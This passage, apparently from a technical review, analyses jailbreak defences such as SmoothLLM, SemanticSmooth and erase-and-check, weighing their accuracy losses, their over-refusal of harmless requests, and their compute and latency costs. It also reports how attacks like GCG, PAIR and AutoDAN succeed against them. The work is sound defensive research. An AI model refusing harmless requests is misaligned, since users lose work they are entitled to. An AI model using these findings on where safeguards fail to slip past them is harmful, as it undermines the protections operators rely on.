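The fourth test is IFEval, a set of about 500 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as writing a film review without capital letters. Ji and colleagues, including all four SmoothLLM researchers, used it in 2024. Swaps cut Vicuna's score from 46.8% to 18.7%, Llama 2's from 44.7% to 14.3%, and GPT-3.5's from 60.8% to 38.3%. Even the smallest of these losses, GPT-3.5's 22.5 points, is slightly larger than the largest loss in the multiple-choice tables, which was 21.6 points for Llama 2 on PIQA with two swapped copies.

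AlpacaEval scores fell less than IFEval scores. Vicuna lost 60% of its IFEval score and 32% of its AlpacaEval score, while GPT-3.5 lost 37% and 16%. A model that slightly misreads a request can still write a decent essay, which a judge may well prefer to the older model's, but the essay fails IFEval if it misses the one requirement that the program checks.

Newer evidence comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, a different group from the one behind JailGuard. Mai, Hong and colleagues had already reported in 2024, in the paper behind the benchmark USEBench, that jailbreak defences degrade performance. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy, refusals and computing cost together for 11 defences on six small open models. They report accuracy for three of those models, all from 2024, on these tests:

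- GSM8K consists of about 1,300 school mathematics problems that take several steps to solve. The model has to produce the answer itself.
- IFEval is the test of exact instructions described above.
- MMLU-Pro consists of difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly with ten options. Zhang and colleagues used about 1,300 questions each in law and mathematics, and 900 in health.

With SmoothLLM, the scores changed as follows (in per cent, without and then with the defence):

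| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81 → 55 | 55 → 44 | 80 → 72 |
| IFEval | 75 → 65 | 51 → 45 | 54 → 50 |
| MMLU-Pro mathematics | 48 → 38 | 26 → 24 | 56 → 56 |
| MMLU-Pro health | 53 → 51 | 42 → 41 | 49 → 48 |
| MMLU-Pro law | 31 → 31 | 24 → 24 | 31 → 31 |

Zhang and colleagues do not report N, q or the kind of change they used. N was probably about six, because SmoothLLM processed about six times as many tokens as the undefended model. IFEval scores fell by only 4 to 10 points in their tests, while Ji and colleagues found drops of 22 to 30 points with swaps. A lower q, a gentler kind of change or the newer models could each explain the smaller drop, but it is hard to say which without knowing q.

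The GSM8K losses are much too large to be due to chance. The four-point IFEval loss on Qwen2 is less certain because with 500 prompts a difference of that size could be mostly noise.

The law result looks too good, because Zhang and colleagues report a change of 0.000 for all three models. On 1,300 questions, this means the number of right answers did not change. Random misspellings should make at least a few right answers wrong or wrong answers right. Even if SmoothLLM had changed only 26 answers per model, with gains and losses equally likely, the chance of them cancelling exactly would be about 15% for one model and 0.4% for all three. It seems more likely that the altered copies never affected the answers to these questions, perhaps because of how the test was run. We should not take the law scores as evidence that models answer misspelled legal questions just as accurately.

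Comparison with the other defences shows that the loss comes from altering the request, and that repeating the query does not make up for it. Retokenization, which sends the model a single version of the request broken into smaller tokens than usual, lowered GSM8K scores by 12 to 23 points and did more harm than SmoothLLM on Mistral and Qwen2. A perplexity filter, which leaves the request unchanged, had no effect on GSM8K or MMLU-Pro and lowered IFEval scores by about one point.

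Such a filter stops GCG about as well as SmoothLLM does, so a defender who chooses SmoothLLM against gibberish suffixes gets worse answers for almost no gain, unless the filter refuses too many harmless requests. The accuracy loss is easier to justify when the attacks are fluent.

### Why sums and exact instructions break more easily

Ordinary language contains more letters than a reader needs. A model can recover "photosynthesis" from "photosynth#sis" because no other word fits, but nothing in "35 boxes" shows that the user wrote 15. If a problem contains five digits that matter, all of them survive swaps at q = 5% in 77% of copies, and if it contains ten, all survive in 60%.

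Exact instructions are easily damaged for a similar reason. A requirement such as "at least 300 words" or "no capital letters" takes up only a few characters, and the model can't infer it from the rest of the prompt. If "no" becomes "n%", the model may ignore the rule or do the opposite. Alterations do less harm to multiple-choice answers, because the options help the model work out the question, and a model that has understood nothing will still sometimes pick the right one.

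The mathematics scores allow a rough check of this explanation, since GSM8K and MMLU-Pro mathematics both depend on numbers but only MMLU-Pro lists answer options. Guessing scores nothing on GSM8K and about 10% on MMLU-Pro. Llama 3.1 lost 32% of its GSM8K score and 28% of its lead over guessing on MMLU-Pro, so the options made little difference. They seem to have mattered more for Mistral, which lost 21% and 12% on the same two measures, and for Qwen2, which lost 10% and nothing. Numbers look like the main weakness, and listing the options protects some models more than others.

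Answer options do not always help. In the PIQA benchmark, the two options often differ by only a word or two, so a few wrong characters can erase the difference between them.

### Code, names and long documents

None of these tests measures the effect on code, proper names or long documents separately, though all are common in real requests. If the explanation above is right, answers involving them would get worse, but for partly different reasons.

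Code has little redundancy, and small marks carry meaning. Suppose a user pastes a 400-character function and asks why it crashes. At q = 5%, each copy contains 20 new errors. The model may find and clearly explain some of these, and the user will then look for a bug that is not in their file. Each copy has different errors, so a careful reader who saw all the responses could discard complaints that appear only once, but SmoothLLM returns just one response. Proofreading requests would fail in the same way.

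The damage to a name depends on how well known it is. A model can probably restore "Shakesp7are", but it has no basis for correcting an unfamiliar client's surname. If a user requests a letter to Ms Okonkwo, all seven letters of her name survive swaps at q = 5% in 70% of copies. If the model copies the name as given, the other 30% of replies will misspell it. Order numbers, email addresses and drug doses carry the same risk, with worse consequences.

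Longer documents contain more errors, but the density of errors stays the same. The code that Robey and colleagues released changes q per cent of the characters in a text, so a contract of 20,000 characters receives 1,000 changes at q = 5%. A summary should remain accurate because it draws on many sentences that repeat and support one another, but the answer to a question about one date or sum of money depends on a single passage and may be wrong if that passage is altered.

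When a question depends on a short passage in a long document, swaps alter that passage far more often than patches do. If the passage is 40 characters long, swaps change at least one character of it in 87% of copies. A 1,000-character patch touches it in only 5 or 6% of copies, although it usually makes the passage unreadable when it does. Patches should therefore be the safer choice for looking things up in long documents, at least for clean performance.

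The operator also cannot lower q for long texts without weakening the protection. At q = 5%, an attack string of 100 characters receives five changes on average, whether it is in a short question or at the end of a contract. At q = 0.5%, it would usually receive none. Keeping the same protection therefore means damaging more characters as the document grows, unless the defence can identify the suspicious part.

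### Rewriting the request instead of misspelling it

One remedy is to change the wording while keeping the meaning. (Another, which adds noise to the numbers that represent each token inside the model, also avoids spelling errors.) SemanticSmooth, the system of Ji and colleagues, has the model rewrite the request in one of seven ways before answering, and still votes on whether to refuse. Here are the scores that Ji and colleagues report for several versions, in per cent, with IFEval first and AlpacaEval second:

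| Defence | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 / 86.9 | 44.7 / 90.4 | 60.8 / 92.7 |
| SmoothLLM, swap | 18.7 / 58.7 | 14.3 / 67.9 | 38.3 / 77.6 |
| SmoothLLM, patch | 29.2 / 70.1 | 25.8 / 75.2 | 43.3 / 80.2 |
| Spelling correction | 42.9 / 81.9 | 29.7 / 80.1 | 55.5 / 89.2 |
| Paraphrase | 40.7 / 76.0 | 28.2 / 75.9 | 50.4 / 85.9 |
| Summary | 29.1 / 63.1 | 25.7 / 73.7 | 42.5 / 83.4 |
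| Learned choice of rewrite | 44.2 / 84.4 | 31.1 / 81.9 | 58.7 / 90.3 |

Most rewrites do less damage than swaps, but summaries are no better than patches on IFEval. In one example from Ji and colleagues, the user wanted a film review in English, entirely in lower case, and the summary kept the lower case but dropped the requirement about English. Putting the verbs into the past tense turns "Write a detailed review" into "Wrote a detailed review", which is no longer a request. Vicuna still performed fairly well with past-tense prompts, scoring 42.0% on IFEval.

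The rewrites that preserve answers best are weak against fluent attacks. On Vicuna, the attack PAIR succeeded 52% of the time against spelling correction and 28% of the time against summaries. AutoDAN, a program that evolves jailbreaks from hand-written ones, succeeded 50% and 28% of the time. The learned network is meant to avoid this trade-off by choosing rewrites based on the request. It mostly selects summaries and reformatting for attacks, and spelling correction or a change of tense for harmless requests.

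This network cut the success rates of GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN on Vicuna from 100% without a defence to 2%, 20% and 26%. SmoothLLM with swaps cut them to 0%, 46% and 56%. The learned version stopped more of the fluent attacks and gave much better answers, which is good evidence that misspelling a request damages it more than necessary. The attack results come from only 50 harmful requests, so each request accounts for two percentage points.

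The improvement was smaller when the attacker could target the defended system directly. On Vicuna, PAIR then succeeded 34% of the time and AutoDAN 42%, compared with 48% and 56% against SmoothLLM with swaps. The network recognises attacks by what they look like, so it would probably do worse on attacks that look like ordinary requests.

Ji and colleagues trained the network on 50 GCG attacks, 50 PAIR attacks and 50 IFEval prompts. They tested it on different prompts, but the IFEval scores still measure its performance on a kind of request it saw in training. They did not train it on AlpacaEval, where Vicuna lost only 2.5 points, so the network did not simply learn to recognise IFEval. In the version published in December 2025, they report strong clean performance on AlpacaEval and PIQA, neither of which tests whether a model follows exact instructions as strictly as IFEval does.

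Llama 2 did much worse than the other two models. Its IFEval score fell by almost 14 points even with the learned network, and by 15 with spelling correction alone, although spelling correction should barely change a correctly spelt request. This is probably because each model rewrites its own requests, and a model of 7 billion parameters sometimes rewrites them badly. Using a stronger model for the rewriting might help, but would require more computation.

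Zhang and colleagues found an even larger effect with one of their 11 defences, in which the model paraphrases the request once and answers the paraphrase, with no voting. Llama 3.1's IFEval score fell from 75% to 18%, and the other two models' scores fell to 19%. GSM8K scores fell by 15 to 23 points. Paraphrasing also made the models less safe in some cases, perhaps because the new wording softened the request. Llama 3.1 accepted 31.5% of plainly unsafe requests after paraphrasing them, compared with 7.5% without a defence.

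These results are compatible with those for SemanticSmooth, since the models, paraphrasing instructions and number of copies differ. But they show that a defender has to check for each model whether rewriting preserves the meaning. Rewriting can also cause problems with code and proofreading. If a user asks what is wrong with a sentence or a function, a spelling correction may repair the fault before the model sees it, and the model will then answer that everything is fine.

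### Using the copies only to detect attacks

The other remedy is to use the altered copies only to decide whether the request is an attack. If the request passes, the model answers the original, so only false alarms can lower accuracy. If the undefended model answers a share A of requests correctly and the defence wrongly refuses a share f of them, the expected accuracy is A × (1 − f), assuming that false alarms are equally common among requests the model would have got right and wrong.

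On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 lost almost a third of its score under SmoothLLM, so a detector that answered the original prompt would do better as long as it refused fewer than about 32% of harmless problems. That limit would be about 20% for Mistral and 10% for Qwen2.

SmoothLLM's version of this idea is the variant with the raised threshold, which Robey and colleagues call a "tilted" vote. They report that it matched the undefended model on IFEval at every perturbation rate they tested. With 10 copies and a perturbation rate of 5%, GCG attacks on Vicuna succeeded 0% of the time and PAIR attacks 43%, compared with 58% and 82% without a defence.

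The rule as printed cannot have produced these numbers. If an attack fails on even one copy, it reaches the model intact. If it succeeds on all ten, the defence returns one of the harmful responses. The attacker does about as well as with no defence in both cases, so GCG's success rate should have stayed near 58%.

The rule makes sense if the actions that follow "harmful" and "harmless" verdicts are swapped. With a keyword judge, which labels every response except a refusal as "harmful", the user would then receive a refusal if any of the ten copies drew one, and otherwise the model would answer the original prompt. An attack would have to work on every copy, while most harmless requests would get the model's normal answer. The swapped rule fits both the reported protection and the reported accuracy, but it is a guess about what Robey and colleagues ran.

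The code that Robey and colleagues released does not settle the question, because it contains only the ordinary majority vote and returns a randomly chosen response to an altered copy. An independent version, in PandaGuard's *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.smoothllm*, does the same. A developer who installs either version gets the accuracy losses described above, however well the tilted vote may have worked.

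If the guess is right, the PAIR result also suggests that PAIR's prompts do not all resist misspelling equally. If every prompt had the same 58% chance of surviving each copy, fewer than 1% would survive all ten. A success rate of 43% would mean that roughly half of the PAIR prompts that worked on Vicuna were almost immune to misspelling at q = 5%, and that more copies would not stop them.

Any rule for combining the results has to distinguish a refusal from a harmless answer. A judge that checks only for harmful content labels both harmless. During an attack, the model refuses most of the altered copies, the judge labels those refusals harmless, and the defence forwards the attack to the model. Lin and colleagues' rule avoids this because it counts acceptances.

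Counting acceptances in this way gives up little or no protection compared with SmoothLLM's ordinary vote, because in both designs an attack succeeds when it works on more than half of the copies. But a successful attacker gets a reply to the undamaged prompt, which may be more complete than a reply to a misspelt one. The defence also has to generate one more full answer after the vote, unless it generates that answer alongside the copies and discards it if the vote is to refuse.

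## Harmless requests that are refused

A defence that uses the altered copies only to detect attacks affects honest users through false alarms, which are harmless requests that it mistakes for attacks. Over-refusal also includes harmless requests that the model would have refused without the defence. If a model refuses 5% of harmless requests and a defence blocks 1% of the rest, the system refuses 5.95% of them, of which the defence adds 0.95 percentage points. If the system accepts a request but answers it badly, for example by giving the wrong number of eggs because a digit was changed, this lowers clean performance but does not count as a false alarm. Accuracy tests usually count both refusals and wrong answers as failures, so a falling score does not show which has increased.

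### How the aggregation rule changes the error rate

Suppose a defence checks 20 versions of each request and blocks the request if any check flags it. Each check wrongly flags a harmless version 0.5% of the time. If the errors are independent, a harmless request passes all 20 checks with probability 0.995^20, or 0.905, so the defence blocks 9.5% of harmless requests. If the errors coincide perfectly, every check flags the same harmless requests, so the defence blocks only 0.5% of harmless requests.

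Real errors fall between these extremes, because some harmless requests look more suspicious than others. Suppose the filter makes no errors on 99 out of 100 harmless requests, but errs on half of the versions of the other one. The average error per check is still 0.5%, but the defence now blocks only 1% of harmless requests.

Requiring more flags before blocking a request greatly reduces false alarms if errors are independent. The false-alarm rate falls from 9.5% to 0.45% if the defence requires two flags, and to 0.013% if it requires three. With a majority rule, which requires 11, the rate is practically zero. But if the errors are concentrated on one request in 100, as above, a majority rule still blocks 0.4% of harmless requests, only slightly fewer than a single check does.

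The majority rule also lets through any attack that goes undetected in most copies. If each check has an independent 40% chance of catching an attack, 20 checks will almost certainly produce at least one flag, but they will produce a majority only 13% of the time. A rule requiring two flags would catch 99.9% of such attacks, but it fails when only one version exposes the attack, which can happen in erase-and-check.

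### False alarms in erase-and-check

Erase-and-check blocks a request if the filter flags even one version, because its guarantee depends on the version from which the whole attack string has been deleted. Kumar and colleagues worked out what would happen under a majority rule. With a maximum of 20 deletions from the end, the filter checks 21 versions, including the full prompt. If the attack string has 15 tokens, 15 of those versions still contain some of it, and a skilled attacker may get all of those past the filter. The other six are too few for a majority. The guarantee would therefore cover attack strings of at most ten tokens, half the maximum deletion, and the limit would be lower if the filter stops recognising the harmful request once the deletions cut into it.

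The price of the one-flag rule was low in the original tests:

| Deletions and filter | Maximum tokens deleted | Harmless requests | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the end, Llama 2 | 20 | 520 | about 3% |
| From the end, DistilBERT | 20 | 120 | about 2% |
| Any unbroken run, DistilBERT | 10, 20 or 30 | 120 | 1.7% |
| Any subset, DistilBERT | 2 or 4 | 120 | 0% |
| Any subset, DistilBERT | 6 | 120 | 0.8% |

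With 120 requests, 1.7% means two false alarms, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 6%.

The test requests were also easy. Kumar and colleagues got them by asking ChatGPT for safe and useful prompts, and the published examples concern subjects such as solar energy, Halloween and Marie Curie. Deleting words from these is unlikely to leave anything alarming. DistilBERT had a further advantage because Kumar and colleagues trained it on requests from the same source, including shortened versions.

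The requests were also short, averaging 14 tokens, which probably explains why the false-alarm rate did not change when the maximum deletion length rose from 10 to 30 tokens. A 14-token request has 96 versions if the defence deletes runs of up to 10 tokens, and only ten more if it deletes longer runs. A 200-token request has 3,811 versions with runs of up to 20. A false-alarm rate of 1.7% on the short request would become about 45% on the long one if the filter's errors were independent, but would stay at 1.7% if they coincided perfectly. It is impossible to tell from tests on short requests which is closer to the truth.

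As expected, Llama 2, which had no special training for this task, became less accurate on harmless requests. Its accuracy fell faster when it had to check every unbroken run, and Kumar and colleagues stopped at 12 deletions because both accuracy and speed had worsened. They attribute the errors to the larger number of versions.

### Why a 1% false-alarm rate can be high

The false-alarm rate a service can tolerate depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a service receives one million requests a day, of which 1,000 are attacks and 999,000 are harmless. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the defence flags 9,990 harmless requests, and even if it catches every attack, only about 9% of the flagged requests are attacks. At 3%, it flags almost 30,000 harmless requests, and at the 9.5% of the earlier example, about 95,000. The false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1% or lower for at least half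 of the flagged requests to be attacks.

The comparison is even worse when counting only the attacks that would have succeeded without a defence. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) found in *SoK* that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, with no guardrail inspecting its inputs or outputs, gave harmful responses to 23.7% of attacks, averaged over nine attack methods. At that rate, 237 of the 1,000 daily attacks would succeed, so a defence that stopped them all would refuse about 42 harmless requests for each harmful response it prevented.

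Flagging some harmless requests may be acceptable if the harmful responses the defence is meant to prevent are dangerous enough, or if a flag only triggers a second check. It is harder to justify if each flag ends the conversation.

### SmoothLLM and questions that sound dangerous

SmoothLLM never blocks a request itself, but its vote can make a refusal more likely. With a keyword judge, it returns a refusal whenever at least half of the copies draw one. The binomial formula for stopping an attack therefore also gives the chance of refusing a harmless request, if r, the chance that the model refuses a single copy, replaces α:

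| r | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 6 | N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The tie rule that makes two copies so effective against attacks also nearly doubles the refusals of a harmless request with a low r. Using six or ten copies protects requests that the model rarely refuses, but not those that it refuses more than half of the time. (A judge that looked for harmful content would find all the responses harmless and return one at random, which would leave the refusal rate at r.)

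Misspelling can also raise r itself. If a few characters of "process" are wrong in a question about how to kill a computer process, the model may miss that the question is harmless and refuse because of the word "kill".

Zhang and colleagues measured refusals in their July 2026 comparison of 11 defences. They used two sets of harmless requests. XSTest consists of questions that contain sensitive words but have an innocent meaning, and Open Assistant consists of ordinary requests from real users. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, sorted the responses into compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. These are the full refusals, in per cent, first with no defence, then with SmoothLLM, then with a perplexity filter:

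| Model | XSTest | Open Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6.8 / 10.8 / 20.4 | 1.6 / 3.5 / 43.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.4 / 15.2 / 16.8 | 2.8 / 4.7 / 44.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.8 / 5.2 / 18.0 | 1.6 / 1.6 / 42.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.4 / 2.4 / 11.6 | 2.0 / 3.5 / 43.3 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 0.8 / 4.8 / 14.0 | 2.8 / 3.6 / 44.9 |
| Qwen2 7B | 8.0 / 14.9 / 18.4 | 1.6 / 3.5 / 43.3 |

On XSTest, SmoothLLM roughly doubled the average refusal rate, from 4.5% to 8.9%. Gemma 2's refusals more than doubled, while Llama 3.1's barely changed. Zhang and colleagues give 200 requests for XSTest and 1,000 for Open Assistant, but the percentages fit about 250 in each set. Assuming 250, Gemma 2 went from 16 refusals to 38, an increase too large to be chance, and Llama 3.1 went from 12 to 13. Most of the differences on Open Assistant are only a few requests and could be noise.

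With SmoothLLM, Gemma refused more harmless requests but was no more cautious about harmful ones. XSTest also contains plainly unsafe requests, and Gemma accepted 11.1% of these without a defence and 11.0% with SmoothLLM. Qwen2's acceptance of unsafe requests fell from 15% to 11%. The unsafe requests contain no attack strings, so these rates don't measure the protection SmoothLLM was designed to provide.

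Llama 3.1 lost 26 points on GSM8K with SmoothLLM. Its refusal rate for ordinary requests stayed at 1.6%, so it probably lost those points through wrong answers rather than refusals.

Wang and colleagues found a higher rate for SmoothLLM with swaps at q = 10%. Their normalised scores imply that it flagged between 11 and 13% of 1,000 requests from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that look toxic. SmoothLLM has no filter of its own, so this figure presumably includes requests that Llama 3 would have refused anyway. SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate from 13 to 2%, but the average success rate across all nine attacks rose from 23.7 to 30.3%, mostly because of one attack that spreads a harmful request over several messages.

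### How the choice of test requests hides refusals

In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the perplexity filter fully refused 43 to 45% of ordinary chat requests from Open Assistant but left GSM8K accuracy unchanged. SmoothLLM lowered GSM8K accuracy by 8 to 26 points but did almost no harm on Open Assistant. An operator who looked at only one of these datasets would therefore misjudge both defences.

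The difference probably comes from how the requests are written. The school mathematics problems in GSM8K are in carefully edited English, while chat requests can contain typing errors, fragments, pasted code and unusual names, any of which can make the text improbable enough for the filter to reject. This would also explain why the filter refused far fewer XSTest questions than ordinary requests, even though XSTest was designed to provoke refusals.

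A perplexity filter's false-alarm rate also depends on its threshold. Wang and colleagues set theirs at the highest perplexity found in a set of plain harmful requests. Their filter then had the lowest false-alarm rate on OR-Bench of all the guardrails they tested, but it also let through 62% of GCG prompts. A filter can therefore have few false alarms because it blocks few prompts of any kind. A filter that stops GCG as well as SmoothLLM does is the better choice only if its false-alarm rate on the operator's own traffic is acceptable at the same threshold.

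An easy set of harmless requests can also hide the extra refusals that repeated queries cause. *JailbreakBench* (2024), which introduced the JBB-Behaviors requests, tested several defences, including SmoothLLM and erase-and-check, on 100 harmless requests with Vicuna and Llama 2. None raised refusals substantially. The paper describes this test as a simple sanity check for overly cautious systems, and 100 requests can't support much more than that. An increase like the average one on XSTest would add about four refusals.

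### Confused replies to garbled copies

All these rates depend on how the judge labels responses that are neither answers nor refusals, such as the confused replies Robey and colleagues got when they heavily altered prompts. A keyword judge counts such a reply as a jailbreak unless it contains an apology.

A defender who uses the same keyword judge for attack tests and for tests on harmless requests will overestimate attack success and underestimate the damage to ordinary users. This is because the judge counts a useless reply as a success for the attacker in the first test and as an acceptance in the second.

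The judge can mistake an apology in reply to a harmless request for a safety refusal, and the aggregation rule determines how often this leads the defence to refuse the request. If each of ten altered copies independently has a 5% chance of causing this mistake, a majority vote almost never refuses the request, but a rule that refuses after a single apology does so about 40% of the time.

The Llama 2 filter in erase-and-check has a similar weakness. Kumar and colleagues' program flags a request unless the filter's response contains a phrase such as "not harmful", so a rambling or confused response raises a false alarm. To limit this, they instruct Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" whenever a request is unclear, too short or incomplete. This should reduce false alarms on shortened requests, but it may also make the filter pass a harmful request that is hard to understand.

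A judge makes fewer mistakes when it reads more of the exchange. Wang and colleagues report that WildGuard, a model trained to recognise harmful content, flagged more than 10% of the OR-Bench requests when it read only the request, but fewer than 5% when it also read the response. Even a capable judge can mislabel a reply if none of its categories fit. The three categories that Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini do not include confusion, so some of SmoothLLM's apparent refusals may be replies from a model that could not read the question.

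Labelling confused replies separately would make the measurements clearer, but the defence would still need a rule for counting them. Suppose an attack succeeds on four of ten altered copies of a prompt, three produce refusals, and three produce confused replies. If the defence leaves the confused replies out of the vote, the attack wins four to three. If it counts them as harmless, the attack loses six to four, but the defence may then return a confused reply, including to users whose harmless requests became unreadable when altered.

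## Added computation and waiting time

Running the copies side by side shortens the user's wait but leaves the total computation unchanged. Published running times for SmoothLLM differ widely, largely because the researchers ran the copies in different ways.

### The price of a request

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge one price for input tokens, which the model reads, and a higher price for output tokens, which it writes. The cost of one request under a multi-query defence is then:

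cost = N × (x × a + y × b + J + R) + F

Here x and y are the numbers of input and output tokens for each copy, and a and b are their prices per token. J is the cost of judging one response, R is the cost of rewriting one copy, and F is the cost of a fresh answer to the original request, which some designs generate after the vote. For SmoothLLM with a keyword judge, J, R and F are practically zero.

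Suppose a model charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A request of 500 tokens with a 400-token answer then costs $0.005 without a defence, $0.001 for the input and $0.004 for the output. Sending ten copies of the request raises this to $0.05, before the cost of judging the answers. For a service with a million such requests a day, the daily cost would rise from $5,000 to $50,000.

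A language model used as a judge adds to the cost. If it reads 100 tokens of instructions and the 400-token response, then writes a five-token verdict, each judgement costs about $0.001 at the same prices. Rewriting the request costs much more, because a paraphrase is about as long as the request and the operator pays the output price for it. With 100 tokens of instructions, one rewrite costs $0.0062, more than the answer itself.

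| Defence | Cost per request | Multiple of the undefended cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.005 | 1 |
| Ten copies, keyword judge | $0.050 | 10 |
| Ten copies, language-model judge | $0.061 | 12 |
| Ten rewritten copies, language-model judge | $0.123 | 25 |

A smaller model could do the judging and rewriting with less computation. PandaGuard's *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.semantic_smoothllm*, a public version of SemanticSmooth, uses a separate model for the rewriting and by default caps each rewrite at 300 tokens. The cap limits the computation, but a full paraphrase of a 500-token request would not fit.

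Robey and colleagues accurately describe SmoothLLM with two copies as costing "one extra query", but that query doubles the bill. They also count not having to retrain the model as an advantage. Retraining is expensive, but it is done once and adds very little to the cost of each answer. Defences that avoid it often move the expense to every request, as Xu, Hu and colleagues point out in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*. In the example, ten copies add $45,000 a day for as long as the service runs.

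### Altered copies and cached computation

A language model processes a prompt in order and stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache. These results depend on the token and everything before it. If two prompts begin with the same text, the server can compute the shared beginning once, but it must recompute everything after the first difference.

Repeated sampling for accuracy benefits greatly from reusing computation, because it sends the same prompt every time. Altered copies benefit much less, because they can reuse only the computation for the text before the first change. A 500-token request has roughly 2,000 characters, and swaps at q = 10% change 200 of them. On average, only nine characters, or about two tokens, come before the first swap. With a patch of 200 characters, on average 45% of the request comes before the patch, so patched copies can reuse almost half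 of the computation. Paraphrases often differ from the first word.

The code that Robey and colleagues released alters only the user's text, so a server could process anything that comes before it, such as a long set of operator instructions, once for all the copies.

Caching saves more money on longer requests. Suppose a provider charges a tenth of the normal price for cached input tokens. Ten identical copies of the 500-token request would then cost $0.042 instead of $0.05. The saving is small because most of the cost is for the answers, which the model has to generate separately each time. With a 20,000-token document and the same 400-token answer, the undefended request would cost $0.044, ten identical copies about $0.12, and ten altered copies $0.44.

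### Erase-and-check on longer requests

SmoothLLM makes N copies however long the request is. In erase-and-check, which runs a safety filter on the request and on versions with some tokens deleted, the number of checks can depend on the request's length, n, as well as on the maximum number of deletions, d:

- Deleting tokens from the end requires d + 1 checks.
- Deleting any one unbroken run requires 1 + d × n − d(d − 1)/2 checks.
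- Deleting any subset requires C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d) checks.

| Deletion pattern | n = 50 | n = 200 | n = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens from the end | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Any run of up to 20 tokens | 811 | 3,811 | 9,811 |
| Any subset of up to 2 tokens | 1,276 | 20,101 | 125,251 |
| Any subset of up to 6 tokens | 18 million | 85 billion | 21 trillion |

Robey and colleagues criticise this kind of filtering because its complexity grows with the length of the prompt, which they say makes it intractable for most jailbreaking attacks. The criticism is fair when the filter deletes runs or subsets, but too harsh when it deletes only from the end, because a longer prompt then makes each check longer without adding more checks.

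At $2 per million input tokens, checking the 21 truncated versions of a 500-token request costs about $0.02, less than half of what SmoothLLM adds with ten copies. Checking every version made by removing a run of up to 20 tokens means processing 4.8 million tokens. This costs $9.61, while the undefended system answers the same request for half a cent. A small classifier such as DistilBERT would be far cheaper per check, but it would still have to check almost 10,000 versions. Kumar and colleagues therefore proposed cheaper variants, including one that checks only a random sample of the versions.

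Caching can reduce the added computation when the defence deletes words from the end of a request. Each shortened version is the beginning of the full request, so a filter that processes text in order, such as Llama 2, could reuse nearly all of its earlier work if its instructions come before the request. DistilBERT processes text in both directions at once, so removing the last word changes its results for every other word, and it cannot reuse any earlier work.

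In *SecurityLingua*, Li, Ahn and colleagues (2025) measured a much smaller workload for erase-and-check, which they limited to 20 versions per request. It added about 9,000 tokens per query, while SmoothLLM with ten copies added 4,260. Their own method, in which a small model extracts the intention behind a request and shows it to the main model, added 32 tokens, or about 11% of the prompt's length, so the prompts must have averaged about 290 tokens. Checking every run of up to 20 tokens in a prompt of that length would require about 1.6 million tokens, so the 9,000 figure applies only to a light version of erase-and-check.

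### Batches and the slowest copy

An operator can shorten the wait by sending the copies to separate machines or by batching them, which means processing them together on one graphics card (GPU). To generate a token, the card must load all of the model's parameters from memory. Llama 3.1 8B takes up 16 GB at two bytes per parameter, and an Nvidia A6000 can load 768 GB a second, so each token takes at least 21 milliseconds. The card spends most of that time moving data. When it generates ten responses at once, it can use the parameters for all ten each time it loads them, so the batch takes only a little longer than a single response.

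Running the copies of a request in parallel avoids extra waiting only if the GPU has spare capacity. A busy service already batches requests from different users, so ten copies of one request take the place of requests from ten users. The operator then needs about ten times as many GPUs to serve the same number of users.

Batching also requires memory, because each copy has its own key-value cache. Llama 3.1 8B stores about 130 kilobytes per token. Ten copies of the request in the price example need 1.2 GB, but ten copies of the 20,000-token document need 27 GB. Together with the parameters, that nearly fills the A6000's 48 GB.

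The defence has to wait for the slow copies, whichever way the operator runs them. If 1% of single calls are slow and the delays are independent, the chance that a group of N calls contains at least one slow call is 1 − 0.99^N. This is 2% for two copies, 9.6% for ten and 18% for twenty. If the delays come from an overloaded machine that handles all the copies, they coincide and the chance stays close to 1%.

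Even without any faults, waiting for several responses takes longer than waiting for one, because their lengths vary. Suppose the lengths are spread evenly between 200 and 600 tokens. The average is 400, but the longest of ten averages 564, so a defence that waits for all ten takes about 41% longer than a typical single response. The code that Robey and colleagues released has this delay because it checks the responses only after the whole batch is finished. A defence that stops once the remaining copies cannot change the verdict would avoid some of this delay.

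Default settings can make a large difference to waiting time. PandaGuard runs SmoothLLM with three copies in one batch. Its version of SemanticSmooth also uses three copies but has a default batch size of one. If it processes them one at a time, the user waits for three rewrites and three answers in a row.

### Why the first word arrives late

SmoothLLM cannot show any words until the vote is settled, because the user might otherwise read the beginning of a response that is then outvoted.

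The keyword judge in the released code also needs each complete response, because a refusal phrase at the end can change the label.

The size of the delay follows from measurements by Zhang and colleagues, in which Llama 3.1 8B took about 25 milliseconds per output token on an A6000. Input tokens took far less time. One of the defences they tested, PriorityGoal, adds about 740 tokens of instructions to each request. After allowing for slightly shorter answers, this made each request only about 0.15 seconds slower, or 0.2 milliseconds per input token. At these speeds, the 500-token request and 400-token answer would give the following waits:

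| Arrangement | First word | Complete answer |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.1 s | 10 s |
| Ten copies on separate machines | 14 s | 14 s |
| Ten copies on separate machines, then a new answer to the original | 14 s | 24 s |
| Ten copies one after another | 101 s | 101 s |

These times exclude the judge and use the response lengths from the previous example. With ten machines, the complete answer arrives only 4 seconds later than without a defence, but the user sees nothing for the first 14 seconds. An operator who reported only the time to the complete answer would hide most of this change.

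### Models that write out their reasoning

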